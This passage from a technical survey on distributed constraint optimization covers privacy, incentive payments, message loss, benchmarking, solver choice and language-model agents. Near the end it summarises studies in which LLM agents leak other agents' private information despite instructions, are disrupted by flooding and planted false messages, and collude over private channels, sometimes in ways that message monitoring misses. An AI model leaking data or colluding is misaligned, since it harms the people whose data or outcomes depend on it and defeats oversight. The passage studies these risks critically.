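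| P2-DPOP+ | who takes part, final values, constraints | ran out of time with 10 agents |

None of them completely hides which agents share constraints. On meeting problems with three people and eight time slots, the encrypted solver P2-DPOP could schedule no more than four meetings. Faster computers would help, but the tables would still grow exponentially. Full secrecy is therefore practical only for very small problems, while P-DPOP's partial protection is feasible for medium-sized ones.

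These guarantees also assume that agents follow the rules and do not share what they learn. In the example, x1 could give x2 the key, which would let x2 read x3's costs. Later researchers built secure versions of SyncBB and of local search by groups. *A Privacy Preserving Collusion Secure DCOP Algorithm* (2019) presents the first secure DCOP solver that is immune to such collusion.

### Making honesty pay

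A secure solver keeps Ann's costs from the others but does not stop her from lying about them. In the best plan, M1 is at 11, which costs Ann 1, and M2 is at 10, which costs Cy nothing. If Ann claims that 11 would cost her 5, the best plan appears to be M1 at 10 and M2 at 9. Ann's cost falls to 0 but Cy's rises to 2, so the true total rises from 1 to 2.

M-DPOP prevents this with Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments, a standard tool from economics. Each agent pays a bank the amount by which its preferences raise the other agents' costs:

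payment = the others' cost in the chosen plan − the others' lowest possible cost if the agents ignored this agent's preferences.

Bo has no preferences, so only Ann and Cy matter here. If both are honest, Cy's cost is 0 with or without Ann's preferences, and Ann pays nothing. If Ann lies, Cy's cost is 2 instead of 0, so Ann has to pay 2:

| Ann's report | Cost of Ann's time | Ann's payment | Ann's total |
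|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exaggerated | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With these payments, an agent no longer gains by lying. The payments can be in an artificial currency, and Petcu and colleagues suggest that a company could give each employee a weekly allowance of it.

In a distributed algorithm, agents can also cheat by miscalculating or withholding messages. Petcu and colleagues prove that no agent can gain by departing from any part of M-DPOP as long as the other agents follow it, whatever their preferences are. The proof does not cover groups of agents that cheat together.

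To calculate the payments, the agents have to solve the problem again without each agent in turn, and the excluded agent must not be able to interfere. With 100 agents, this means solving 101 problems in total. M-DPOP reduces the work by reusing earlier results that the excluded agent could not have influenced. In tests on meeting scheduling, this avoided up to 87 per cent of the extra computation. In auctions for bundles of goods, the saving fell from almost 100 per cent on very sparse problems to about 20 per cent on dense ones.

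The bigger drawback is that the agents lose the money they pay. In the honest plan, Cy pays 1, because Ann could have had M1 at 10 for free if Cy had no preferences. The plan costs only 1, so the payment doubles the total cost. In some of the experiments, payments took up to 35 per cent of the total utility.

Simply returning the money would bring back the incentive to lie. If Ann received a share of Cy's payment, she could report a cost of 1.9 for 11 o'clock instead of 1. The plan would stay the same, because the alternative costs 2, but Cy would pay 1.9 and Ann's share would grow. Economists have found ways to return part of the money safely, but M-DPOP does not include them. M-DPOP still needs a bank that everyone trusts, although the bank does not have to solve the problem.

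### When agents pay different costs

Ordinary DCOPs also assume that a constraint has a single cost for each combination of values. Often the two agents are affected differently. Suppose one neighbour runs a noisy washing machine by day or by night, and the other sleeps with the window open or closed:

| Machine | Window | Cost to the machine's owner | Cost to the sleeper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
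| Day | Open | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Day | Closed | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Night | Open | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Night | Closed | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A problem with constraints like this is an asymmetric DCOP. The goal is still to minimise the total, so the best choice is to run the machine by day and open the window. But local search can now raise the total. If the agents start at this optimum and run MGM on their own costs, the machine's owner sees a gain of 3 and switches to the night, which raises the total to 5. The sleeper then closes the window, and the total falls to 4 and stays there. MGM could not raise the total in an ordinary DCOP, because an agent's own saving always equals the fall in the total.

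The simplest remedy is to add the two costs and use an ordinary DCOP, but then each agent has to reveal its costs to the other. To avoid this, each agent can apply its own costs to a private copy of the other's variable, as in the meeting problem. Such copies can trap local search, and Léauté and Faltings warn that the copies can also reveal an agent's final choice to its neighbours.

Agents can have asymmetric costs and still cooperate fully. According to Fioretto and colleagues, full cooperation is by far the most common assumption in DCOP research, and only a modest amount of work considers alternatives. A designer whose agents belong to competing companies therefore has far fewer algorithms to choose from.

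### Lost messages

Most DCOP algorithms assume that every message eventually arrives. If a message is lost, the agents can wait for each other forever. In ADOPT, for example, if a COST message from x2 to x1 is lost, x1 waits for the costs while x2 waits for a new value from x1.

Acknowledging every message would prevent this but would add traffic and delays. Modi instead uses a timeout, since an ADOPT agent can determine from its own bounds whether it has finished. If it has not finished and receives no messages for a set time, it resends its current value and costs. Only the final message telling an agent to stop needs an acknowledgement. With these changes, ADOPT still finds the optimum as long as some messages get through.

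Modi tested this on 3-colouring problems with three edges per agent, using 18 runs for each setting. The figures are percentages of the results without any losses:

| Messages lost | Running time, 8 agents | Running time, 10 agents | Running time, 12 agents | Messages received, 12 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 104 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| 10% | 111 | 106 | 105 | 93 |
| 20% | 129 | 121 | 119 | 93 |

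Every run found the optimum. Modi took the last column as a sign that losing messages on purpose might reduce the agents' work, but that column counts only the messages that arrived. If a fifth of all messages are lost and the agents still receive 93 per cent of the usual number, they must have sent about 16 per cent more than usual. The results do show that ADOPT tolerates moderate losses, at least on problems with up to 12 agents.

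### Late messages

Delays are a particular problem for algorithms that work in rounds, because every agent has to wait for its slowest neighbour. Suppose an agent has ten neighbours and each message takes between 0 and 100 milliseconds, with all delays equally likely. The slowest of the ten messages takes 91 milliseconds on average. MGM-2 needs five exchanges per round, so an agent waits about 455 milliseconds in each round.

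Agents that do not wait can have trouble agreeing on joint moves. DALO, an earlier asynchronous algorithm, lets agents form groups by asking others to commit to a joint move before a timer runs out. If the timer does not suit the actual delays, the agents keep rejecting each other's requests.

Rachmut, Zivan and Yeoh (2025), in *Latency-Aware 2-Opt Monotonic Local Search for Distributed Constraint Optimization*, replace the rounds with an order of turns. Their algorithm, LAMDLS-2, repeats two phases:

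1. The agents choose numbered colours so that no two neighbours have the same one. Random numbers decide who chooses first, so the colours differ each time.
2. An agent acts once all its neighbours with lower colours have finished. It offers a joint move to a neighbour with the next colour up. If that neighbour accepts, it chooses the best values for both of them. An agent without a partner chooses for itself.

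Neighbours move at the same time only if they are partners, so the total cost never rises. Because the colours keep changing, every pair of neighbours eventually gets a chance to move together. The result is therefore 2-optimal, as with MGM-2, but the agents do not need extra rounds to find partners and compare gains.

The tests used 50 agents and 100 random instances of each kind of problem. LAMDLS-2 and MGM-2 found equally good solutions on random and scale-free networks, and LAMDLS-2 did slightly better on graph colouring. LAMDLS-2 also sent fewer messages, left its agents idle for less time, and slowed down much less as delays grew. On dense problems, it was faster with the longest delays than MGM-2 was with none. Rachmut and colleagues didn't test lost messages, so an agent on an unreliable network would probably still need a timeout like Modi's.

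### Questions to answer before distributing

1. Is there a computer that everyone would trust with the data, and can it collect the data and return a plan before the problem changes? If so, a central solver should be the starting point.
2. What exactly has to stay secret, and from whom? Hiding the participants' identities is affordable on medium-sized problems, but hiding every cost is not. If agents might share what they learn, the solver also has to withstand coalitions.
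3. Could an agent gain by lying? If so, is there a currency for payments, a bank to hold them, and enough benefit left over after the agents have paid?
4. Do two agents ever pay different costs for the same combination, and may they tell each other what those costs are?
5. How long does a message take compared with a calculation, and how many messages get lost? An algorithm that needs thousands of rounds may be fine inside one building but useless over a slow radio link.
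6. What happens if one agent stops responding? If the others would wait for it forever, the system needs a timeout, a way to rebuild the tree, or an algorithm that can carry on without it.

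## Comparing solvers and choosing one

A designer who has decided to distribute a problem still has a dozen or more algorithms to choose from. Published comparisons rarely settle the choice, because they use different measures and test problems, and the ranking depends on both.

### What to measure

A useful comparison includes the solution's cost at regular points during the run, the number of messages and their total size, and some measure of time. The size matters because DPOP sends few messages, but one of them can contain millions of numbers.

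Time is the hardest of these to measure. Counting rounds, or cycles, works if messages take much longer than computation, as Yeoh and colleagues point out. They expected cycles to become a better measure as processors got faster, since transmission times would stay about the same. But cycle counts ignore computation time. *Completeness and Performance Of The APO Algorithm* (2014) notes that every centralised algorithm solves a problem in one cycle, however long that cycle takes. Cycle counts understate DPOP's running time for the same reason.

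Running time in seconds can be misleading because researchers often simulate all the agents on one computer. The simulation adds up work that real agents would do at the same time, and it delivers messages almost instantly.

Non-concurrent constraint checks (NCCCs) are a compromise. A constraint check is one look-up of a cost, and NCCCs count only the checks on the longest chain of steps that had to wait for each other. The rules are simple:

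- Each agent has a counter that starts at 0, and adds 1 for every check it makes.
- Every message carries its sender's counter.
- An agent that receives a message adds t to the number in it, where t is the transmission time expressed in checks. If the result is higher than the agent's own counter, the agent adopts it.

The highest counter at the end is the running time. In the four-agent instance under DPOP, x3 looks up two costs for each of eight combinations, which makes 16 checks. Meanwhile, x4 makes 4. When both tables have arrived, x2's counter stands at 16, and its four checks on the constraint with x1 bring it to 20. The agents have made 24 checks in total, but x4's four took no extra time. SyncBB also makes 24 checks on this instance, all of them one after another:

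| | Checks by all agents | NCCCs if t = 0 | NCCCs if t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPOP | 24 | 20 | 60 |
| SyncBB | 24 | 24 | 184 |

If every check takes equally long, a clock on a single machine shows a tie. With t = 10, DPOP has a chain of four messages and SyncBB has a chain of 16, so DPOP is three times as fast. (Building DPOP's tree first would add up to 80.)

NCCCs can also mislead because the time per check can change with problem size. *On the ratio of communications to computation in DCR efficiency metrics* (2008) found that a check in one ADOPT program took about 3 microseconds with 8 agents and 28 with 40, probably because the program had to maintain larger data structures. A graph of NCCCs would therefore understate how quickly the real running time grows. The paper suggests measuring the time per check at each problem size and calculating t from the delays in the intended network.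 With a delay of 200 milliseconds, t was about 62,500 checks for 8 agents and 7,000 for 40.

Zivan and Meisels (2006) point out in *Generic run-time measurement for DisCSPs search algorithms* that the counting also assumes every message triggers some computation. Some researchers count other basic operations instead of constraint checks. For example, Rachmut, Zivan and Yeoh recorded the solution's cost after every 10,000 non-concurrent logic operations.

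Tests should include realistic message delays, because they affect some algorithms much more than others. In *Message delay and DisCSP search algorithms* (2006), Zivan and Meisels tested three algorithms for distributed constraint satisfaction. Delays greatly slowed the two that ran a single search, one synchronous and one asynchronous, but hardly affected the one that ran several searches at once.

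Programming errors can also distort a comparison. *Releasing FRODO Version 2.19.1* (Léauté, 2025) and earlier release notes document several in FRODO, a Java library of DCOP algorithms. Until version 2.18 in 2020, a fault in the link to an external constraint solver made each check slower than the one before. Fixing it made ADOPT up to 100 times faster on meeting scheduling, but DSA only 3 times faster, so the fault could easily have reversed a ranking by clock time. Version 2.18 also corrected the NCCC counts, which had left out some checks.

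### Standard test problems

Five kinds of problem appear in many papers. These are the versions in *GDBA Revisited*:

| Problem | Size | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph | 120 agents, constraints between 10% or 60% of the pairs | many neighbours and widely varying costs |
| Scale-free network | 120 agents, each new one linked to three others | a few hubs with far more work than the rest |
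| Square lattice | 10 × 10 agents | many short cycles, and up to 18 steps between agents |
| Graph colouring | 120 agents, three colours, constraints between 5% of the pairs | many equally good choices |
| Meeting scheduling | 20 meetings, 20 time slots, 90 people with two meetings each | travel times that rule out many combinations |

Solver rankings change between problem types because algorithms exploit different features. GDBA, for example, came last on the scale-free networks and lattices but did well on colouring and meeting scheduling, where many entries in each table share the lowest cost. In a colouring table, six of the nine entries share it. When two meetings need a gap of eight slots, 156 of the 400 combinations have zero cost. A random table with 100 entries and costs from 0 to 100 usually has only one or two entries with the lowest cost, so GDBA penalises almost every entry.

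Results can also depend on how the problem is formulated. The meeting problems in *GDBA Revisited* have one variable per meeting, so the results may not carry over to models with private copies, where local search can get stuck in any valid plan. The best test problems are therefore instances from the application itself, in the formulation the agents will use.

Unequal tuning can also bias a comparison. *GDBA Revisited* tested DSA only with a switching probability of 0.8, but chose the DGLS settings that worked best on each group of problems. This may explain some of DGLS's lead over DSA.

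### The best cost so far

The anytime cost is the cost of the best assignment the agents have found so far. Without it, a result can depend on when the experimenter happens to stop the run. When GDBA escaped from the all-zeros assignment on the four-agent instance, the total cost rose from 4 to 7 before it fell to 0. An experimenter who stopped at the peak would record a current cost of 7, although the agents had already found an assignment with a cost of 4.

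A graph of the anytime cost also shows which algorithm is best for a given deadline, since one that improves slowly at first, such as MGM-2, may later reach a lower cost than the others. If the real agents can't record their best assignment, the current cost matters more, so reporting both is safest.

### Software

FRODO is the better maintained of the two main libraries. It includes DPOP and many of its variants, SyncBB, AFB, ADOPT, DSA, MGM, MGM-2, Max-Sum and DUCT. SourceForge's *FRODO 2* lists it under the Affero GPL, an open-source licence. Version 2.19 came out in July 2025, after five years without a release, and 2.19.1 followed in October 2025. Léauté announced in the 2.19 release that work was under way on a major overhaul, which will become version 3.0. Since version 2.19, DSA, MGM and MGM-2 have stopped after 100 cycles by default, which may be too early for a fair comparison.

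*pyDCOP*, by Rust, Picard and Ramparany, presents a Python library for networks of small devices. According to Orange's *Study distributed constraints optimization problems with pyDCOP*, its agents can run on one computer or several, including single-board computers such as the Raspberry Pi. In *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems (DCOP) in python*, the description of a fork (an independent copy) of the library, rpgoldman warns that nobody maintains the original any more. rpgoldman patches the fork for personal use and doesn't promise to maintain it. Python's standard installer still installs the old version. FRODO is therefore the natural choice for comparing algorithms, while the pyDCOP fork suits experiments on small devices by a team that can fix problems itself.

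### What each algorithm needs

The table shows how each algorithm's resource requirements grow in the worst case. There are n agents with one variable each, d values per variable, at most l neighbours per agent and at most k variables per constraint. The pseudo-tree has induced width w and height h, and T is the number of rounds. Memory excludes the original cost tables.

| Algorithm | Optimal? | Time per agent | Memory per agent | Messages in total | Largest message |
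|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyncBB, AFB | yes | d^n | n | d^n | n |
| ADOPT, BnB-ADOPT | yes | d^n | n + l × d | d^n | n |
| DPOP | yes | d^(w+1) | d^w | 2(n − 1), once the tree exists | d^w |
| Max-Sum | on trees | T × l × d^k | l × d | T × n × l | d |
| DSA, MGM | no | T × l × d | l | T × n × l | 1 |
| DGLS | no | T × l × d² | l × d² | T × n × l | 1 |
| DUCT | no | T × l × d | d^h | T × n | n |
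| Distributed Gibbs | no | T × l × d | l | T × n × l | 1 |

Most of these figures agree with the survey by Fioretto and colleagues, but a few need correcting or explaining. For DUCT's memory, the survey gives d^w in its table, d^n in the text and d^h in a footnote. The footnote is right if each agent receives the values of all the agents above it, because the agent may then need a record for every combination of those values. In a chain, d^h approaches d^n. A bound of d^w would be enough only if agents kept separate records for just the values in their separators. In practice, an agent receives one combination per round, so it stores at most 1,000 after 1,000 rounds.

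The survey's figure of d^l for Max-Sum's time and memory applies when a single constraint covers all of an agent's neighbours. Pairwise constraints need far less of both. The survey also leaves out a factor of d in DPOP's time, which accounts for the values an agent tries in each row.

### Choosing an algorithm

1. Does the application need the optimum? Even if it doesn't, steps 2 and 3 are worth doing, because the optimum is sometimes cheap to find.
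2. What is the induced width? Build a pseudo-tree and find the largest separator. Trying a few different roots may lower the width.
3. How much memory does each agent have? DPOP's largest table takes about 4 × d^w bytes. If the agents can store it and send it in time, use DPOP. If it is slightly too large, try RMB-DPOP, or H-DPOP if hard constraints rule out most rows. If none of these fits and the application can do without the optimum, go to step 5.
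4. May agents talk to agents that are not their neighbours? If so, use ConcFB or AFB. Otherwise use BnB-ADOPT. If a trial on realistic instances is too slow, give up the guarantee of an optimum and continue.
5. Are there hard constraints? If so, avoid DUCT and Distributed Gibbs. Give local search and Max-Sum large finite penalties, and check that the final plan is valid.
6. Does the application need a limit on how far the solution is from the optimum? Bounded Max-Sum suits sparse graphs. Weighted BnB-ADOPT and A-DPOP are worth trying when the exact versions are only a little too slow or too large.
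7. How large are the domains? With ten values, a pairwise constraint has 100 combinations, and damped Max-Sum and DGLS are both good candidates. With 1,000 values it has a million, which Max-Sum may have to check in every round. DGLS is no better, because it updates whole tables of penalties. DSA and MGM compare only 1,000 values per neighbour.

If partial centralisation is acceptable, PC-DPOP is a safer choice than OptAPO. Fioretto and colleagues recommend OptAPO for this case, but their advice relies on the early comparisons that counted only cycles.

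### Fifteen offices and 500 sensors

Suppose 15 offices have to schedule 18 meetings, each between two offices, in ten time slots, and want the best possible plan. Each office keeps a private copy of the variable for each of its meetings, which gives 36 variables. If the pseudo-tree has a width of 5, the largest table has 10^5 entries and takes 400 kilobytes. This fits in the memory of any office computer, so DPOP is the right choice and steps 4 to 7 are unnecessary.

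One busy office can change the result. If the head office attends ten of the meetings, its ten copies all constrain each other, so the lowest one has at least nine others in its separator. The table has at least 10^9 entries, which take 4 gigabytes. But the ten meetings must all be at different times, so only 3.6 million combinations of the nine are valid. H-DPOP is therefore worth trying before giving up on an exact method.

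Now suppose 500 battery-powered sensors each choose one of four modes, with a penalty whenever neighbours duplicate each other's work. Each sensor has eight neighbours and 8 kilobytes of memory. They are arranged in a grid of about 22 by 23, so the width is at least 22 and DPOP's largest table would have over 10^13 entries, far too many to fit in a sensor's memory. A complete search over 500 variables is unlikely to finish. There are no hard constraints, and the operator doesn't need a guarantee.

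This leaves DSA, DGLS and damped Max-Sum, which all fit in memory, so the choice depends on how much battery energy they use. A DSA agent sends the same value to all its neighbours, so it needs only one radio broadcast per round, and none if its value hasn't changed. The whole network therefore needs at most 500 broadcasts per round. Max-Sum sends a different message to each neighbour, which takes about 4,000 messages per round, each containing four numbers. DGLS uses more energy than DSA but less than Max-Sum, because its agents also broadcast their gains and sometimes send notices about penalties. DSA is therefore the one to start with, and Max-Sum is worth the extra energy only if it finds much better solutions.

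### Signs of a wrong choice

Running out of memory usually means that the width is too large for DPOP or that DUCT has recorded too many combinations. For DPOP, you can predict this by calculating d^w before the first run. Adding memory rarely helps for long, because a slightly larger width uses it up.

If the current cost keeps swinging up and down but the anytime cost (the best found so far) is still falling, the agents are exploring usefully. If the anytime cost has stopped falling, neighbours may be reacting to each other's old choices. The remedy is a lower switching probability in DSA, and more damping in Max-Sum, with or without splitting the constraints.

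If the agents stop improving their solution after a few rounds, that suggests a local optimum, though they may have found the best solution. Restarting from several random assignments helps to tell which. On the four-agent instance, where MGM gets stuck from five of the 16 possible starts, a few restarts would probably reveal the problem. If the final costs differ widely, the next step is to try an algorithm that can escape local optima, such as DGLS. If every valid plan is a local optimum, as can happen when agents hold private copies of meetings, changing the formulation may help more than changing the algorithm.

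## Language models as the agents

All the algorithms described so far need cost tables, but people usually express their preferences in words. Language models can turn instructions or images into constraints for an ordinary algorithm to solve, or they can act as the agents and coordinate by exchanging messages in plain language.

### Turning instructions into costs

Suppose Ann tells a scheduling assistant that 10 o'clock is ideal for M1, 11 is fine and 9 would be a struggle. Her true costs for 9, 10 and 11 are 3, 0 and 1. If a language model writes 5, 0 and 3, it ranks the times correctly but overstates the cost of 11 o'clock. The algorithm then chooses a plan with a true total cost of 2 instead of 1, just as it did when Ann exaggerated that cost on purpose. Even a complete algorithm gives no warning, because it has found the optimum of the problem it received.

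Xu, Wang and Dinh (2026), in *OptiLoop*, measured how often models make such mistakes in supply-chain planning. A language model read a description of one company's costs and limits, and wrote a program to represent that company. A fixed protocol then averaged the quantities proposed by this program and by a trusted, hand-written one, and adjusted prices until the two agreed. The quantities are continuous, so this is not a DCOP, but the division of labour is the same. These are the results for 40 test problems with five runs each:

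| Checks on the program | Private costs correct | Joint plan optimal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 48% |
| It runs and gives a feasible answer | 66% | 68.5% |
| As above, plus a trial negotiation and repairs | 80% | 80% |
| As above, plus lessons from 40 training problems | 93% | 89% |

A program can still run when a cost is missing or is attached to a fixed number instead of a decision. The trial negotiation exposes some of these errors. For example, a program that proposes less of an item when the price offered for it rises probably has a sign wrong. Many of the remaining failures came from unusual costs, such as overtime rates, or from ambiguous descriptions, which only the customer can clarify.

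### From DSA to a model that runs everything

Mahmud, Benhamou Goldfajn and Zilberstein (2025), in *Distributed Multi-Agent Coordination Using Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, applied language models to DCOPs directly. In their visual-linguistic DCOPs, or VL-DCOPs, agents receive instructions in words or pictures and have to work out the constraints themselves. The paper compares four kinds of agent:

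| Agent | What the language model does | What ordinary code does |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | nothing | runs a standard algorithm on handwritten cost tables |
| Value-picking | describes the constraints to neighbours and picks a value in each round | runs the rounds of DSA |
| Table-writing | agrees on a cost table with each neighbour | runs DSA on the tables |
| Simulating | decides every step of the algorithm | carries out the steps |

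Value-picking agents never settle on shared costs. If two neighbours should avoid each other's colour, but one prefers red and the other blue, they may disagree about whether it is worse for both to be red or both to be blue. With table-writing agents, each proposes a cost table, reads the other's and revises its own. If they still disagree after a fixed number of rounds, they use a simple rule such as averaging the two tables.

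The tests covered three tasks: graph colouring with preferences in words, graph colouring with preferences shown in charts, and meeting scheduling with preferences in words. Each task had ten instances with ten agents, 23 links between agents and four values per variable. These are the average costs over the second half of each run:

| | Colouring, words | Colouring, charts | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
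| DSA with handwritten tables | 74.9 | 68.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, value-picking | 88.1 | 90.2 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, table-writing | 111.5 | 128.2 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, simulating | 89.5 | 91.5 | 41.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, value-picking | 95.3 | 100.5 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, table-writing | 103.3 | 102.2 | 48.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, simulating | 159.9 | 159.8 | 65.1 |
| Random values | 161.1 | 159.5 | 67.1 |

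GPT-4o mini did better than DSA on the meeting problems, but this version of DSA was a weak baseline, satisfying only 39 per cent of the constraints in those problems. Each DSA agent took its best value with probability 0.9 and a random one otherwise, so neighbours must often have changed values at the same time.

These models did poorly at simulating an algorithm. Llama did hardly better than random. GPT-4o mini ran the first ten rounds perfectly, but after that got only about 65 per cent of its decisions right.

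Picking values usually gave lower costs than writing tables, and Mahmud and colleagues conclude that models find it harder to infer a cost table. But tables have two practical advantages. First, they let agents add up the total cost and return to the best assignment they have found, whereas agents that pick values cannot tell which round was best. With GPT-4o on the first colouring task, the best assignment using tables cost 74.2, while the value-picking agents averaged 100.5. Second, tables need fewer calls to the model. An agent has 4.6 neighbours on average, so with two rounds of discussion it needs roughly ten calls, compared with 50 for picking a value in each of 50 rounds.

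A small model can also learn one task well. Mahmud and colleagues trained ModernBERT, which has 0.4 billion parameters, on 8,000 of DSA's decisions. On random colouring problems with 50 agents, agents that used it to pick values reached a cost of 420, almost the same as DSA's 423, while agents that used GPT-4o mini reached 513. But ModernBERT did much worse when the instructions differed in length or structure from its training examples.

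### Coordinating without an algorithm

Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AgentsNet*, left the choice of method entirely to the models. Each agent knows the task, its neighbours' names and the number of rounds. In every round, all agents write to their neighbours at the same time, and they read the replies in the next round. After the last round, each agent gives its answer. There are five tasks:

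- **Colouring:** neighbours choose different colours. There are Δ + 1 colours, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours any agent has.
- **Matching:** agents pair up with neighbours until no two unpaired neighbours are left.
- **Vertex cover:** the agents choose coordinators so that every link has one at an end and no coordinator is superfluous.
- **Leader election:** exactly one agent declares itself leader.
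- **Consensus:** all agents choose 0 or all choose 1.

The difficulty in these tasks is agreeing on a procedure and following it. None of them requires a long search. In the colouring task, agents that choose in turn always find a free colour, because their neighbours can use at most Δ of them. With only three colours, the problem is NP-complete.

The main tests used 27 networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents. This is the share of runs that four of the ten models solved:

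| Model | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover | Leader | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 75% | 73% | 89% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 55% | 40% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 55% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5% | 12% | 22% | 86% | 99% |

Success generally fell as the networks grew. In a separate test of Gemini 2.0 Flash with 20 to 100 agents, it dropped to almost zero on all five tasks at 100 agents. The scoring explains part of this decline, because one wrong answer fails the whole run. If each agent independently had a 97 per cent chance of answering correctly, a run with 16 agents would succeed 61 per cent of the time and a run with 100 agents only 5 per cent.

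The transcripts show other causes. Some groups agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. In others, agents followed their own strategies without telling their neighbours. Agents also tended to believe what their neighbours told them, even when it was wrong. But some agents noticed a clash between two others and helped to resolve it.

### Giving the models part of an algorithm

In *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether instructions taken from an algorithm help LLM agents coordinate. They ran three AgentsNet tasks on 15 networks of 16 agents with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their Symbolic Guidance Taxonomy ranges from no guidance to the complete algorithm in pseudocode. At the levels in between, agents receive only the main procedure or only the helper functions, such as the rule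 for proposing a colour.

The algorithm is simple and uses priorities. Each agent commits to a choice once its higher-priority neighbours have done so. For comparison, ordinary Python code also ran the algorithm without a language model.

To measure the error in colouring, Rachmut and colleagues count the clashes, E, and calculate ln(1 + E²). They call E² the sum of squared error, or SSE. No clashes give 0, one gives 0.69, two give 1.61 and three give 2.30. Squaring makes additional clashes count for more, while the logarithm keeps a few very bad runs from dominating the average. The other tasks use similar counts. These are the mean errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

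| Guidance | Colouring, Δ + 1 colours | Matching | Vertex cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
| Helper functions in words | 0.55 | 0.78 | 2.21 |
| Helper functions in pseudocode | 0.34 | 0.80 | 3.03 |
| Main procedure in pseudocode | 1.05 | 1.85 | 2.34 |
| Full pseudocode | 0.76 | 2.61 | 3.48 |
| Ordinary code, no model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pseudocode for the helper functions reduced the error on colouring from the equivalent of about two and a half clashes to less than one, but full pseudocode made the result on matching much worse. The smaller differences are within the margin of error. Every kind of guidance generally improved Llama's results but hardly changed Qwen's.

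Ordinary code solved all of these problems, so there is no reason to use a language model once the task is this well defined. The result was less clear on harder versions, such as 3-colouring, where the code used either the same priority rule or a complete backtracking search. Only the backtracking search guarantees an optimal answer, but it had to stop after the same small number of rounds as the models, and some Gemini agents then did better. A local search such as DSA would have been a fairer comparison with so few rounds.

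All the models in these tests are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so their scores are poor evidence of what current models can do.

### Models propose, code checks

In two papers from October 2026, models suggest changes and code decides which to accept. Li, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization*, illustrate the need for this with a program that should apply a discount once. One agent adds the discount to the pricing module, another adds it to the checkout module, and a third repairs the receipt. The starting cost is 3. Either discount edit alone would lower it by 2, and the receipt repair alone would lower it by 1. But applying all three gives a cost of 2, because the customer gets the discount twice. Applying only the pricing edit and the receipt repair brings the cost to 0.

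The remedy is similar to MGM. A central checker calculates how much each proposal would lower the cost on its own. The coordinator then accepts a group of proposals that share no constraint, so the total reduction is exactly the sum of their individual reductions.

If the agents are divided into κ groups of this kind, the best group has at least 1/κ of the total gain. The guaranteed share can be higher if groups overlap. A ring of five agents needs three separate groups, which guarantees a third of the gain. The ring also has five pairs of agents that are not neighbours, and each agent belongs to two of them, so the best pair has at least two fifths of the gain. Li and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing among the same proposals can guarantee more.

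Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *Local Work, Global Progress*, tested the approach on robot routing with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model. Three agents each planned routes for three robots and received the checker's reports of collisions with the other agents' robots. The team found collision-free plans in every run, and its plans were better than those of a single agent in charge of all the robots. Without the collision reports, the team rarely avoided collisions. On a larger task, six agents typically finished their search about twice as fast as one agent, although a team uses more computation in total.

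The method can still get stuck. In the four-agent instance, no agent acting alone can improve on the all-zeros assignment, so the checker would reject every change. The convergence proof in Ilin and Richtárik assumes that no such traps exist. Putting one agent in charge of x1, x2 and x3 would remove this trap, because that agent could switch all three together.

### Agents that leak or collude

Free conversation also creates security problems. DCOPs are convenient for studying them because researchers know the objective and can calculate the damage. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents a test system in which agents communicate through blackboards, shared message logs that are each open to certain agents. Each agent has private preferences written in ordinary language. The tasks are scheduling meetings, choosing outfits with matching or contrasting colours, and timing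 household appliances to reduce demand on the main grid.

On a scale from the worst possible plan (0) to the best (100), agents using GPT-4.1 mini averaged 81.8 on meeting scheduling. Nakamura and colleagues then attacked them in several ways:

- An agent had instructions not to reveal other agents' private information, but it gave the information to an agent that asked, with 100 per cent accuracy.
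- Flooding agents with more text than they could process caused an error in all 30 runs.
- One hostile agent lowered the average score only to 81.7.
- False messages planted in three planning rounds lowered it to 79.1.

The paper concludes that one hostile agent can misalign the whole system, but a fall of 0.1 points does not support this. Scores varied by several points anyway, so even the fall to 79.1 could be chance. The leak and the flooding attack are much stronger findings.

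*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, studies secret cooperation. They gave two agents a private channel and measured each agent's regret, the amount it could have gained by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. If the pair's average regret is lower than that of the other agents, the pair has an advantage. A language model also rated the conversations for signs of collusion.

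The pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models without any instruction to collude. The paper treats this as evidence that most models tend to collude, but 11 or more increases would occur about a third of the time even if the channel had no effect. When the pair was told to favour itself, its advantage rose in 15 models, which would be very unlikely by chance. Some agents planned to collude in their messages but then chose ordinary actions, so neither reading the messages nor checking the outcome is enough to detect collusion.

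In a hospital task, coalitions achieved their aims more reliably when they included the agent that controlled shared supplies. Coalitions that aimed to benefit themselves left the overall result about as good as it was without collusion, but those that aimed to sabotage it made it clearly worse. Monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims against reliable data both reduced collusion.

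### Formulate or negotiate?

There is a strong case for letting a model formulate the problem and an algorithm solve it when people can state their goals in advance. People can inspect a cost table before anyone acts on it, and the algorithm runs predictably with little compute. This also leaves the solving to ordinary code, which is better suited to it. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on running a power grid within its physical limits. Leading models failed most of the tasks, and reasoning models still failed in the most complex settings.

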